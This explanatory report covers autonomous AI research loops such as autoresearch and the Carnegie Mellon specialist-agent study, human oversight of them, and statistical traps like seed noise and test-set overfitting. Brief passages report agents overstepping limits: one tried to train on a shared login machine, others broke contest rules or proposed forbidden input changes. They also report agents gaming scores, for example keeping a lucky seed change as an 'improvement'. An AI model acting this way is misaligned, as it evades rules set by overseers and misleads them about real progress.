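# Autonomous AI research agents and human oversight of machine-learning search

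## How an autonomous research loop works

In an autonomous research loop, an AI agent repeatedly changes a machine-learning program, runs it, reads the resulting score and decides for itself what to try next. The agent is usually a coding agent, meaning a large language model that can edit files and run commands, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. Researchers have long run the same cycle by hand. Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, described doing so in the notes to *nanochat* (2025), his small open project for training language models. He would change something in the code, rerun a small model and see if it helped. In March 2026 he gave that job to an agent and published the set-up as *autoresearch* (2026).

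Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, called parameters, to improve its predictions on example data. A hyperparameter is a setting fixed before training starts, such as the number of layers or the learning rate, which governs how far each update moves the parameters. A validation score measures how well the trained model performs on data not used in training. Autoresearch uses a validation score called bits per byte. If a model assigns probability *p* to a held-out text of *N* bytes, its score is −log₂(*p*)/*N*, and lower is better. A model that guessed every byte at random would score 8. A score of 1 means that the model gives the correct next byte a one-in-two chance, on (geometric) average. Counting by bytes allows a fair comparison between models that split text into different units.

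### One cycle

Three files matter in Karpathy's repository. `prepare.py` contains the data preparation and the *evaluator*, the code that scores a run, which the rules forbid the agent to change. The agent works in `train.py`, about 630 lines that define the model, the optimizer (the procedure that turns errors into parameter updates) and the training loop. In this file, "everything is fair game", in the README's words. `train.py` contains most of the *recipe*, the full program that trains a model, but the data handling is in `prepare.py`. In `program.md`, a person writes in plain English what the agent should pursue and what it must leave alone.

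The agent first runs `train.py` unchanged to get a baseline. Then it picks an idea, edits the file and starts a training run, which always ends after five minutes. The evaluator prints the score in bits per byte. Early on, the agent halved the batch, the amount of text the model processes before each update, from about 524,000 tokens to 262,000. Smaller batches allow more updates in five minutes. The score improved, so the agent kept the change.

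Each such attempt is a *trial*, which consists of a stated hypothesis, a code change, a measured outcome and a status such as kept, discarded or crashed. The agent logs every trial as a row with the saved version of the code, the score, the memory used, the status and a short description. Such a log is the loop's *lineage*, the shared record that agents read before they propose a new trial. *Agentic-imodels* (2026) uses a similar log for designing interpretable prediction models. Its agent records the name, idea and scores of every model in a spreadsheet file, and the researchers entered the results of standard models before launch so that the agent had scores to beat.

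The *keep-or-discard rule* compares the new trial's score, *s*, with the best score so far, *b*, where lower is better. If *s* < *b*, the agent keeps the change and *s* becomes the new *b*. Otherwise the agent restores the previous code. Each new trial therefore starts from code that includes every change kept so far. The rule is greedy, so it discards a change that makes the score slightly worse on its own but would improve it in combination with a later change.

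The five-minute limit also affects the outcome. It allows about 12 trials an hour, or 100 in a night, and makes a large slow model directly comparable with a small fast one. But the search selects the best recipe for five minutes of training on that particular machine. In hopechong's Hacker News thread *Scaling Karpathy's Autoresearch* (2026), the commenter herf asked about a method that learns quickly in the first five minutes and then stalls. The rule would keep such a method. Another commenter, gwern, agreed that the search can get stuck this way and suggested extrapolating the learning curves and occasionally giving old candidates a longer run.

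Once the loop starts, no one needs to be present. The instruction file, as quoted by the software vendor Verdent, tells the agent "do NOT pause to ask the human if you should continue", because the human might be asleep. The README also advises users to disable all permissions when they start the agent. The ban on modifying the evaluator is also a sentence in the instruction file, so the agent's compliance is the main protection for the score in this set-up.

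Little of this is specific to language models. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a loop that builds software that uses a speech transcript to identify which Quran verses a person has recited. It argues that the pattern extends to any task with a fast metric that a script can compute. That condition excludes many tasks. The Decoder reported that Karpathy expects weaker progress where results are hard to measure.

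### The first results

The first chart that Karpathy published showed 83 trials, of which the agent had kept 15, according to the website Garry's List. *Auto-research*, by the blogger adlrocha, describes the log of a longer overnight session that soon followed. The agent ran 126 experiments in 10.5 hours on one H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, and lowered the score from 0.9979 to 0.9697 bits per byte, a 2.8% reduction. This means that the average chance the model gave to the correct next byte rose from about 50.1% to 51.1%.

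The overnight session started with the findings of an earlier session. The agent applied several of them at once, so part of the gain repeats improvements already known. Two changes that had looked good before did not help the second time. One was a short warm-up period for the learning rate. The other was a new random seed, the number that determines a model's random starting values, which the agent had switched from 42 to 137 and kept as an "improvement". A commenter noticed that entry on the chart in the Hacker News thread that simonpure opened at the launch. The keep-or-discard rule cannot distinguish a change of seed from a change to the training method.

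Autoresearch became famous for a run of about two days in which a private version worked on a 12-layer model. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent tried some 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. Notes on Karpathy's appearance on the *No Priors Podcast* (2026) list some of the problems it found: he had forgotten to add regularization, a restraint on the size of parameters, to one part of the model; he had never tuned how far back some layers look at earlier text; and several optimizer settings were wrong. Finding these oversights in code that an expert had spent a long time tuning by hand is clearly useful, though none of the fixes is a new technique.

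Karpathy then tested the 20 changes on a 24-layer model, measuring how long eight H100s took to train it to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, on 22 evaluations. According to nanochat's *Leaderboard*, that time fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80, or 11%. He trained the model five times with identical settings, and its average score was 0.2690, against the required 0.2565. These results are much better evidence than the score inside the loop because they come from a larger model, a different measure and repeated runs. Karpathy himself decided how far to shorten the training, and stopped where the margin on validation loss became thin.

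The previous record on the same leaderboard, set a few days earlier, came from switching to a different training dataset, which a contributor named ddudek had found. The switch helped cut the time by 27%, from 2.76 hours to 2.02. An agent in the public version of autoresearch could not have made this change, because the data are in the file it may not edit.

### Earlier automated machine learning

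Automated search for better machine-learning programs began decades before language models could write code. The field is called AutoML, and its methods differ most in their *search space*, the set of changes the search can make.

Hyperparameter optimization has the simplest kind of search space. A person lists some settings with a range for each, and an algorithm picks the values. It may pick at random or use Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the earlier scores to choose the next trial. Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, turned autoresearch into such a problem. A script extracted 14 settings from `train.py`, and the researchers supplied the ranges, such as 4 to 24 layers or six possible patterns for the attention window.

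Neural architecture search looks for a network's structure, meaning which layers it has and how they connect. Researchers were already using genetic algorithms for this in 1989. According to Elsken, Metzen and Hutter's 2018 survey *Neural Architecture Search*, it became a mainstream topic after Barret Zoph and Quoc Le got competitive results in 2017 using 800 graphics processors for three to four weeks. In a later design that needed less computation, the algorithm searched only for two small building blocks, which people then stacked in a pattern they chose. The whole search consisted of 40 choices, each from a short list of options.

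A menu like that makes the search easier but also limits what it can find. Elsken and colleagues warned that human assumptions built into the menu may keep a search from finding anything beyond current knowledge. *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a later survey of a thousand papers, repeats the warning. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, much of the accuracy came from the design of the menu. The best search methods reached an error of about 3.5%, and picking at random from the same menu reached about 4%.

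In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) tried to avoid ready-made components by searching over 65 basic operations, roughly those a student learns by the end of high school, with no machine-learning concepts among them. Every candidate was a program with one function to set up memory, one to predict and one to learn. The search started from empty programs. In each cycle, the system drew a few programs at random from the population, copied the best of them and mutated the copy by inserting or removing an instruction, rewriting a whole function at random or altering one argument. The copy then replaced the oldest program in the population.

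The search had some success, rediscovering two-layer neural networks trained by backpropagation, the standard method, and later techniques such as weight averaging. Blind mutation also has to test a huge number of programs, since working ones can be as rare as one in 10¹² even for a trivial task. Real and colleagues tested between 2,000 and 10,000 tiny candidates per second on each processor core, while Autoresearch tests 12 an hour. Autoresearch can work with so few because a language model has absorbed much of the published literature and seldom proposes a random edit.

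### The objection that this is only tuning

Critics soon said that Karpathy had rediscovered part of AutoML. In the launch thread, a commenter named abeppu observed that the improvements on the chart were basically all hyperparameter changes, and asked how the agent would compare with Bayesian optimization given the same number of five-minute runs. Karpathy answered that the agent can modify code arbitrarily, so "the notion of a 'hyperparameter' dissolves". He added that it can home in on a good value step by step, while a conventional sweep tries many values in parallel and wastes most of them. He called the older architecture search "totally useless by comparison" in a reply that Kahn quotes.

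He also conceded that many of the changes tuned existing settings, and that the models seemed unwilling to pursue a research direction creatively. He attributed this unwillingness to "half capability issue and half skill issue".

In a rough check of the kept changes listed on the first chart, seven of the first eleven adjust settings that are also among the 14 Ferreira and colleagues extracted. One of those seven gives the attention window a pattern that is not among their six options. The other four changes adjust numbers written elsewhere in the code, which the extraction had not picked up. So the critics are right that the agent was changing numbers, and Karpathy is right that no list drawn up in advance would quite have covered them, or at least that this one did not. A commenter in the second thread, janalsncm, argued that Bayesian optimization would have found most of these changes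 much faster "if properly parameterized". That parameterization takes some work, because somebody has to decide what goes on the list. The objection about speed has held up fairly well, since in tests with models up to Claude Opus 4.6 the best older algorithm still finished slightly ahead of an agent with free access to the code.

For a second round of autoresearch, Karpathy changed the instruction file to tell the agent to look for inspiration in modded-nanogpt, a community project for fast training. The agent again did plenty of tuning, but it also wrote new architecture code, including a "smear gate" and a "backout" skip connection, and the training time fell from 1.80 hours to 1.65. A sweep over a fixed list of numbers would not have produced that code, but a person had directed the agent to a project full of other people's ideas.

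### Control, auditing and discovery

Karpathy expects every leading AI company to work this way, with swarms of agents tuning small models, the best ideas moving up to larger ones, and humans who "(optionally) contribute on the edges". Kahn notes that autoresearch falls short of self-improvement because the agent modifies a much smaller model rather than itself. The division of labour is still unusual. In the two-day run, a person built the starting recipe, chose the measure of success and decided what to adopt at the end, and by Karpathy's account the agent made all the choices in between. This raises the question of how much control people still have over a search in which nobody intervenes.

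Outsiders also need a way to check what happened. Anyone with eight H100s can rerun the nanochat code that came out of the 700 trials, but the version of autoresearch that produced it is private, and the finished code does not show how many failures preceded it or why the agent kept the changes it did. A loop that corrects an expert's oversights or carries a known technique from one project to another can be very useful to the people who run it, but a faster training time does not show whether such loops also find things that go beyond combinations of known techniques.

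## What people still decide when they do not intervene

Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon University make an unusually explicit claim that people stayed out of a search. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, they had agents running on Claude Opus 4.7 improve three public training recipes over 1,197 trials, with 600 more trials in control runs. They report that after setup and launch, people did not choose proposals, edit recipes, override scores or repair failed trials. People lose something different by giving up each of these four powers.

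### The four powers

Choosing proposals means picking or vetoing an idea before the agent runs it. When people give this up, nobody can stop a wasteful experiment or insist on an idea that the agent ranks low. The agent can also keep repeating an approach that fails. *MLE Agents* (2026) describes a loop that improves a large recommender system. The agent failed in all eight attempts to tune the optimizer, and an engineer redirected it to architecture. In one of the Carnegie Mellon control runs, a lone agent submitted 32 trials around one set of coefficients. All 32 crashed before training began, and nobody redirected the agent.

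Editing recipes means changing the code that trains the model. People give up little control by not doing this, because they can still reject the finished recipe, and it becomes much clearer who deserves credit for the result. But people can leave the recipes alone and still intervene in other ways. *Pando* (2026), a paper on methods for explaining how models behave, includes a log of a research agent's run. People noticed that the processors were underused and rewrote the program that evaluated the agent's experiments, which then ran five times faster. Ning and colleagues rule out this kind of intervention separately by stating that they froze the prompts and the surrounding code before each reported run.

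Overriding scores means rejecting a score the evaluator returned, or accepting a result it rejected. Without this power, people cannot favour the results they like, but they also cannot correct a bad measure, and the keep-or-discard rule then repeats the mistake at every trial. The recommender loop optimized a score for predicting clicks until people realized that the score rewarded predicting trivially predictable clicks, and they recalibrated it while the agent kept running. *Automated Machine Learning Research via Agentic Exploration with Human Oversight*, a workshop paper, proposes leaving this power with people, with agents generating the hypotheses and humans verifying the evaluation.

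If people don't repair the fault behind a failed trial and run it again, the agent decides how to respond, and its response can change the research itself. *NORA* (2026), which presents an agent for spatial data science, warns that after a failure the agent may switch to other data, alter the analysis or even reframe the question. A person should therefore judge whether the new approach is still valid. The Carnegie Mellon agents had less freedom to make such changes because people had fixed the tasks and the scores. About 47% of their main trials still crashed, broke a limit or missed a required accuracy.

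Giving up all four powers makes for a clean experiment, but people can still set the goal, write the instructions, grant tools, and pause or end the search.

### Before the search

The setup that Ning and colleagues published shows how much people decided in advance. The researchers chose three tasks, each with its own score. In Parameter Golf, an OpenAI contest, the goal is the lowest bits per byte from a model that fits in 16 megabytes and trains within ten minutes on eight H100s. NanoChat-D12 uses a 90-minute version of Karpathy's nanochat and scores the model on a set of language tests. In CIFAR-10 Airbench96, the score is the time needed to train an image classifier, and a trial counts only if average accuracy reaches 96%. The researchers also chose the starting recipes and the files agents could edit. The Parameter Golf search began from the contest's public record.

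Karpathy relied on an instruction to protect the evaluator. The Carnegie Mellon group instead put the scoring outside the editable recipe and blocked shell commands that delete files, install software or control other processes. An agent could use the graphics processors only through a single submission tool, which checked the code first. Nobody approved individual actions, and the list of permitted tools served as the safety boundary. People set these limits before the first trial, which is also a kind of human control.

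People also decided what research advice to give the agents. They divided the work among ten specialist agents in Parameter Golf and five in each of the other tasks. In each specialist's prompt, they described what it should work on, what it should leave alone and its "edit radius", the size of change that had worked before. They told the architecture specialist that "your domain's historical wins come from structural changes", and that a proposal to change one number probably belonged to another specialist. They advised the optimizer specialist to change the shape of the learning-rate schedule, since small adjustments to single coefficients rarely had effects larger than the noise. The specialized prompts seem to have helped the agents produce more distinct ideas, since ten agents with identical general prompts produced less than a third as many by the group's own measure.

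The architecture prompt also names specific techniques, including SwiGLU, a type of gated layer. Ning and colleagues list a switch to SwiGLU among the program changes they present as representative. This overlap proves little, because SwiGLU is a standard technique that Claude could have proposed without the prompt, and the final recipe did not use it. Still, readers cannot tell from the log whether the agent came up with the change itself or took it from the prompt.

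The agents could also use files of background knowledge and, in Parameter Golf, a curated library of earlier contest entries. Each entry had tags for its technique, its risk and the specialist it suited. The instructions made web search the main source of ideas and the library a cross-reference.

Finally, people decided when a search should end. By default, the software stopped a run after 48 hours, or after four hours without a kept improvement. One main run has exactly 900 trials, another has exactly 200, and each control has 200. Time limits would be unlikely to produce such round numbers, so presumably somebody also set a limit on trials or chose where to cut the log.

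### During and after the search

The claim that no one intervened covers each reported run from launch to finish, so it depends on where a run begins. The group's totals exclude preliminary work, including runs to develop the prompts and the surrounding software. After an early single-agent run of 91 trials, people revised the prompts to discourage agents from returning to the same ideas. In the revised version, each specialist sees a short list of what its predecessors tried without success. The engineers in *MLE Agents* wrote failed directions into a very similar list while their loop was running. People in both projects judged that agents repeat themselves and need a list, but acting on that judgement counts as an intervention in *MLE Agents* and as setup in this group's work.

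People were also involved during the reported search. Ning and colleagues give a rate of 18.15 trials an hour for the first 200 trials of the ten-specialist run, "excluding human pauses", but do not explain the pauses. Pausing is compatible with giving up all four powers, but it means the search did not always run unattended.

Afterwards, people checked whether any edits had changed the evaluators, decided which trials counted as architecture changes, and judged that the agents had combined known techniques. They also decided what to publish. These decisions largely determine what readers learn about the agents' findings, though they don't affect the findings themselves.

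### Oversight and research direction in the Dublin record

*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026), a study from University College Dublin, lists its interventions individually. A single agent was given about ten weeks to design an image-recognition network that had to use attention only between channels (the feature maps into which it converts a picture), not between places in the picture. The agent ran on a commercial-style command-line tool with one frontier model, which the main text does not name, and tested roughly a hundred hypotheses.

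Their table of human interventions has nine entries. In the version below, the last column classifies each entry by purpose. *Direction* interventions change what the agent is likely to try or what counts as success, and *upkeep* interventions keep the loop working.

| When | What people did | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Start of phase 1 | Issued the research question, constraints, budget and working routine | Direction |
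| During phase 1 | Told the agent to end its turn after submitting a job | Upkeep |
| Before phase 1b | Gave access to the literature, required the agent to use it and permitted code changes | Direction |
| Before phase 2 | Allowed a larger model, set harder data and told the agent to retune | Direction |
| During phase 2 | Pointed out a plateau and put structural ideas ahead of tuning | Direction |
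| During phase 2 | Made the agent read its full log each session and introduced a summary document | Upkeep |
| Before phase 3 | Required bold structural hypotheses and a novelty check, and offered five example directions | Direction |
| Start of phase 3 | Switched to ImageNet-1K, a much larger image benchmark | Direction |
| End of phase 3 | Stopped the programme | Stopping |

Safdar and Saadeldin call all nine entries strategic and say that the agent made every tactical decision, such as which hypothesis to test and how to read the result. They may well be right, but six of the nine still directed the research. The clearest case is the menu of five directions: funnel-shaped networks, low-rank factorization, sparse attention, a mix of local and global attention, and linear or state-space methods. The agent adapted all five, and its best result in that phase used low-rank factorization. According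 to the paper, the agent had not pursued sparse attention or linear and state-space methods on its own, although the brief named them. Safdar and Saadeldin themselves describe the menu as an intervention that shaped direction.

The table covers direction well but leaves out most of the oversight, meaning the work of checking that the agent keeps to the rules and that its results are sound. No entry records a person rejecting a result. According to the appendix, people spent one to two hours a day watching for failures and unblocking the agent while the work was active, which would total 70 to 140 hours if every day of the ten weeks counted. They also wrote a script to block training on the cluster's shared login computer, after the agent had twice attempted it, and another to stop the agent from mistaking queued jobs for running ones.

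Upkeep and research direction are sometimes hard to separate, because upkeep can change the direction by accident. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5 competed to train a small language model in fewer steps. At one point Claude stopped working and people restarted it. It then looked again at the public contributions to the contest and found Contra-Muon, an optimizer that became part of its record-setting recipe. Prime Intellect says that Claude got the idea mostly because of the restart, an effect that would not appear in a log that recorded only "restarted agent".

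The number of interventions is therefore a poor measure of autonomy. *Autonomous Research Project Management as an Agent Skill* (2026) reports only four steering events, but one sent the agent back to look for a more significant idea and allowed it to add software for reading real observational data. *MatHarness* (2026), which describes a loop for materials science, sorts interventions by role: initial specification, domain clarification, goal steering, method constraints, termination, and escalation, where a person resolves something the system cannot justify alone. The Dublin table has no entry that fits escalation.

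### Three positions on the human role

*The AutoResearch Moment* (He, Zhou et al., 2026) argues that the human becomes a research director. It divides an automated project into seven parts: the objective, the instructions and permissions, the search, the policy on what counts as evidence, the budget, the verification procedure, and the rule for releasing a claim. The agent takes over most of the search, and people remain answerable for the other six parts. On this view, a successful run becomes a scientific result only after someone shows that the claim drawn from it is admissible, and papers should come with a record of the objective, the permissions, the discarded branches, the checks, the sources consulted, and who did what.

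He and colleagues concede that this is partly ordinary research leadership, but argue that an agent can test so many branches that choices senior researchers used to make tacitly now need to be written down. They offer no evidence that their bundle of documents improves review. A harder problem is that people cannot always write a good objective in advance. The engineers in *MLE Agents* learned what was wrong with their click score only after the loop had begun to exploit it. The people accountable for the setup therefore also have to keep checking what it produces.

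That is roughly the case for keeping people "on the loop". *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) gives the usual definitions. A person *in* the loop approves every consequential action before it happens, a person *on* the loop monitors and steps in only for exceptions, and with people *out* of the loop the agent acts alone with occasional guidance. Of the published loops it examined, 36% included human approval, mostly for destructive, financial or external actions. It recommends putting the human check on the irreversible step. Most steps in a training search are reversible, which helps explain why researchers are comfortable letting these loops run unattended.

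In *pAI/MSc*, Abdelmoneum, Beneventano and Poggio (2026) use the same phrase for something more active. They define a *steer* as a deliberate human intervention that changes the direction, constraints or scope of a run, and they want a system that turns a strong hypothesis into a serious paper with at most ten steers. They point out that research in general lacks conveniences that autoresearch has, such as a quick test and an automatic score. People therefore remain responsible for novelty, correctness and the decision to publish. The target of ten makes more sense as a way to save human attention for decisions that matter. It is an odd measure of autonomy, since the Dublin run would meet it. *AutoResearchClaw* (2026) also aims to save human attention, and its seven modes range from no human input to approval at every stage.

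Karpathy's stated goal is full autonomy. His announcement, reproduced in Tan's *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab*, asks people to engineer agents that make progress indefinitely without human involvement. There are practical reasons to want this. In Prime Intellect's run, Claude once sat idle for two and a half hours waiting for a person, against its instructions. Human suggestions can also be wrong. In the *Pando* run, people encouraged the agent to try a method it had already considered and set aside, and the test confirmed that the method did not help. Yet Tan says the bottleneck is now the instruction file, which a person writes. Even the advocates of full autonomy therefore leave people to set much of the research direction in advance.

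### When nobody steps in

A run without interventions may still have needed one unless somebody was watching, could recognize a problem and was free to act. At Carnegie Mellon, people had ruled out acting as a condition of the experiment. A dashboard ran alongside the search, but Ning and colleagues do not report who looked at it or what they noticed. Their record is good evidence that the search can continue without help, but it provides little evidence about whether help would have improved the search.

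People who did watch found things to correct. Prime Intellect set out to run its agents autonomously but still intervened about 100 times over some 10,000 training runs. Most interventions were checks on progress, but people also stepped in when agents broke the contest's rules or fixated on one method. Early on, they had to explain that the goal was to keep improving on each new record, although the instructions had said this from the start. In the *Pando* run, the agent proposed altering the inputs to the model it was studying, and people told it the rules forbade this. The run's log records 22 human inputs in 25.5 hours. None pointed the agent to any of its nine breakthroughs, although a nudge to "try radical approaches" got it out of a plateau.

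These setups were looser than Carnegie Mellon's, whose restrictions would have prevented some of the trouble. For example, an agent that can train models only through one tool cannot start a job on the wrong computer. Good engineering may partly explain why people did not intervene at Carnegie Mellon. The restrictions would help less if an agent misread its goal.

*AutoResearchClaw* describes software that pauses less often at stages where the researcher has usually approved. This saves time if the approvals were careful. But careless approvals would reduce the checking just as much, and *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* cites a study in which users trusted plausible-looking plans too readily.

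A better test would be to have people review every trial of a hands-off run and write down what they would have changed, without acting on it. They would need to see more than the scores. In one sample of the Carnegie Mellon log, a kept trial lengthened part of the learning-rate schedule from 25% to 30% and improved the result by 0.0003 bits per byte. The optimizer prompt had included a warning that the effects of such adjustments rarely exceed the noise, and a reviewer could not have told from that row whether the gain was real.

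## What repeated selection does to a noisy score

Two training runs of identical code rarely end with the same score. *Seed noise* is the variation between runs that differ only in their random seed. Jordan (2024), in *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU*, measured it for a fast image-classification recipe by training 10,000 networks with each of several settings. With the recipe's usual method of evaluation, the standard deviation of test accuracy was between 0.116 and 0.128 percentage points.

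Very little of that variation reflects better or worse networks. Jordan estimated that accuracy on fresh images from the same source would vary by only 0.018 to 0.029 points. The rest is chance, due to which 10,000 images are in the test set. Someone who keeps the best seed therefore gets a higher score but practically the same network. Karpathy's agent may have done much the same when it switched the seed from 42 to 137.

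A person working by hand may distrust a small gain and rerun the experiment. An unattended loop instead applies the keep-or-discard rule hundreds of times, and the rule selects for lucky runs as well as good ideas.

### The best of many trials that change nothing

Suppose an agent runs *N* trials and none of its changes has any real effect. Each score is then the same true value μ plus independent normal noise with standard deviation σ (take higher as better). The chance that all *N* scores fall below μ + *x*σ is Φ(*x*)^*N*, where Φ(*x*) is the chance that one standard normal draw falls below *x*. Averaging over that distribution gives an expected best score of μ + κσ, where

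κ = ∫ *x* · *N* φ(*x*) Φ(*x*)^(*N*−1) d*x*

and φ is the normal density. For *N* = 100, κ is about 2.5, and for *N* = 900 it is about 3.2. With a σ of 0.12 points, the best of 100 identical recipes would look 0.3 points better than it is. The effect grows slowly, since nine times as many trials add only 0.7σ, but a gain of one or two σ after a long search means very little.

Some changes do have real effects. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) models this case. If the candidates' real effects have standard deviation *s* and the noise has standard deviation *e*, then on average a fraction *s*²/(*s*² + *e*²) of the winner's lead over the average candidate is real. When *s* and *e* are about equal, about half of the lead disappears on re-measurement. The real fraction shrinks as a recipe improves if the remaining ideas make smaller differences while the noise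 stays the same.

### How many keeps chance produces

If no change matters, the baseline and the first *i* trials are *i* + 1 interchangeable scores, so trial *i* beats all the earlier ones with probability 1/(*i* + 1). The expected number of keeps is therefore

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(*N* + 1),

which is about 4.9 for 200 trials and 6.4 for 900. This result doesn't depend on σ, or even on the noise being normal.

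Ning and colleagues report how many trials each Carnegie Mellon run kept. The comparison with chance below is this report's own calculation from those counts. It assumes that every trial returned a valid score and that none had a real effect.

| Run | Trials | Kept | Expected from noise alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter Golf, ten specialists | 900 | 36 | 6.4 |
| The same run, first 200 trials | 200 | 16 | 4.9 |
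| Parameter Golf, no shared lineage | 200 | 3 | 4.9 |
| NanoChat-D12 | 200 | 5 | 4.9 |

The standard deviation of the chance count is about 2.4 for 900 trials and 2.1 for 200. Luck alone can't plausibly explain 36 keeps, particularly as 20 of them came after trial 200, when about 1.5 would be expected by chance. Without lineage, the agents kept no more trials than expected by chance.

The first assumption is false because many trials crashed or broke a limit, but correcting it changes the expected count little. Cutting 900 trials to 450 lowers the count only to 5.7. In the run without lineage, 61.5% of trials exceeded the time limit for evaluation, which leaves at most 77 valid trials and an expected count of 3.9. In Parameter Golf, the starting score is a public record that the group did not re-measure on its own machines. If those machines consistently gave slightly better scores, that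 would add about one keep.

The count of 36 keeps is compatible with a fairly small number of real improvements, so it would be a mistake to conclude that 30 of them were real. Every real improvement raises the level from which later trials start, and those trials then begin setting records by chance again at the new level. Five large improvements, evenly spaced among 900 trials that otherwise changed nothing, would produce about 33 keeps. This estimate makes a generous allowance for luck, because many real proposals make a recipe worse and are less likely to set a record.

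The size of the gains matters too. NanoChat's five kept changes are almost exactly the number expected by chance, but one of them raised the score from 0.1695 to 0.2029, after the agents had found a way to train on more text in the same time. Noise would have to be very large to produce that gain. In the run without lineage, the total gain was only 0.0036 bits per byte. Noise could produce a gain of that size if σ were about 0.0015, and repeated runs of the starting recipe would provide an estimate of σ.

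### A narrow pass on CIFAR-10

In the Carnegie Mellon CIFAR-10 task, one fast trial averaged 0.95956 accuracy over ten seeds, just below the required 0.96. A later trial shortened the learning-rate warm-up from 10% of training to 5%, averaged 0.96008 and passed. Its recipe became the final one, and Ning and colleagues describe the change as repairing the accuracy margin.

*CIFAR-10 Airbench* (Jordan, 2024), the code repository that contains the starting recipe, reports a mean accuracy of 96.00% over 200 runs but no standard deviation, so the recipe's seed noise has to be estimated. The closest published figures are standard deviations of 0.116 to 0.128 points for related recipes that reach 94% to 95%. If the standard deviation here is 0.12 points, the standard error of a ten-seed mean is 0.12/√10, or about 0.038 points.

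The final recipe passed by 0.008 points, which is a fifth of a standard error, or eight correct predictions out of the 100,000 made in ten runs. The two trials differed by 0.052 points, and the standard error of a difference between two such means is 0.054, so two identical recipes would differ by at least 0.052 points about a third of the time. There is little reason in these scores to believe that the shorter warm-up helped, or that the final recipe averages 96%. The speed gain is less doubtful, because training for 42 passes through the data instead of 45 certainly saves time.

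A gate like this becomes less reliable the more often agents try it. A recipe with a true mean of 95.956% would pass about one time in eight, so six attempts would give it a better than even chance of passing at least once. Agents missed the gate in 81 of the 97 trials, and any close misses among them could have passed with luckier seeds.

More runs would be practical here. With about 43 runs of each recipe, a difference of 0.052 points would equal two standard errors, and at 25 seconds a run, those runs would take a little over half an hour. Confirming a margin of 0.008 points above the gate would take about 900 runs, or six hours.

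Noise at a gate can also mislead agents in the other direction. In *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, Fulcrum (2026) set agents a similar task with a gate at 94%. The first baseline reached almost exactly 94%, so it sometimes failed by chance, and the agents then spent a long time trying to fix it. Fulcrum replaced it with a baseline that had a longer training schedule. Fulcrum measured each recipe only 4 to 16 times during the search, but ran the solutions it analysed in detail 200 times.

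### Learning the test set from its scores

The calculations so far treat trials as independent. Agents that read the lineage make the search *adaptive*, which can distort the score more than picking the best of many runs does.

In a contest with 10,000 yes-or-no questions whose answers are coin flips, nobody can do better than 50% on new questions. If a contestant submits 900 files of random guesses, the luckiest scores about 51.6%. If the contestant then reverses every answer in the files that scored below 50% and takes the majority answer to each question across all 900 files, the result scores about 59% on the contest's questions but still 50% on new ones.

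The contestant never saw an answer or touched the scoring code. A locked evaluator stops agents from changing how a score is computed, but every score it returns still contains some information about the test data, which the lineage passes to later agents. This happens without any cheating when agents keep building on whatever happens to suit those particular test examples.

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues developed the theory of this problem in two 2015 papers, *Preserving Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* and *The Reusable Holdout*. One of their methods returns the estimate from the training data unless it differs from the held-out estimate by more than a threshold, in which case it returns the held-out estimate with noise added. This limits how much each result reveals about the held-out data.

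*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) presents a simpler method for machine-learning competitions. An earlier result had ruled out similar algorithms under a very similar notion of accuracy, but the Ladder avoids that limit by tracking only the best submission so far. It changes the published score only when a submission beats the previous best by more than a set amount (*Patterns, predictions, and actions*, 2021). Otherwise it repeats the old score, so the contestant learns almost nothing from a failed attempt.

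This would be a real loss for a research loop, because Carnegie Mellon's agents used the scores of their failed trials to help choose what to try next. The guarantee also requires a lot of test data. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) puts the number of test examples needed at roughly *M*/ε³, where *M* is the number of accounts one participant controls and ε is the permitted error, so halving the error takes eight times as much data.

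### How much overfitting happens in practice

The coin-flip contestant uses the scores far more efficiently than an ordinary researcher would, and real benchmarks often hold up better than the theory guarantees. Jordan tuned his recipes only for speed on CIFAR-10, then tried the 96% version on three other image collections, changing nothing except to turn off mirrored images for one of them. It beat a standard network on all three. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, it scored 79.76%, compared with 78.04% for the standard network. The comparison favors the fast recipe because it averages its predictions over several views of each image, but there is no sign that the recipe works only on CIFAR-10.

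Bespoke Labs' *AutoResearchExam*, published in September 2026, tests this more directly on 29 research tasks. Agents work for 24 hours with access to validation scores, while a separate program scores their best submissions on hidden data. On average, the hidden scores improved throughout the day, but they sometimes fell after an apparent improvement, as when Claude Fable 5.1 tried to speed up text generation on ordinary processors.

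Selection also inflates scores when the noise comes mainly from the choice of test questions rather than from training seeds, and the effect is larger with small test sets. Hu and Tang had Qwen models, a family of open-weight language models, rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scored better on a fixed set of questions. They checked the results on 600 questions that this process never used. The final score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 questions in the fixed set, and 1 to 5 points too high with 256.

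The worst results came when Qwen3.5-4B started from instructions that were already good. With 16 questions, its reported gains on two tasks were 12.5 and 14.1 points, but accuracy on the unused questions changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points. A training loop that starts from a public record also starts from something already good, though it usually has a much larger test set. Hu and Tang did not study loops that edit training code, so their percentages don't apply directly to them.

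### Remedies and what they cost

The obvious remedy for seed noise is to rerun a promising change with fresh seeds. Averaging *n* runs divides the noise by √*n* but takes *n* times as much compute, so it makes sense only for apparent winners. Five extra runs for each of the 36 changes kept in Parameter Golf would have added 180 runs to the original 900. But fresh seeds don't help with adaptive reuse, because every run still uses the same test data.

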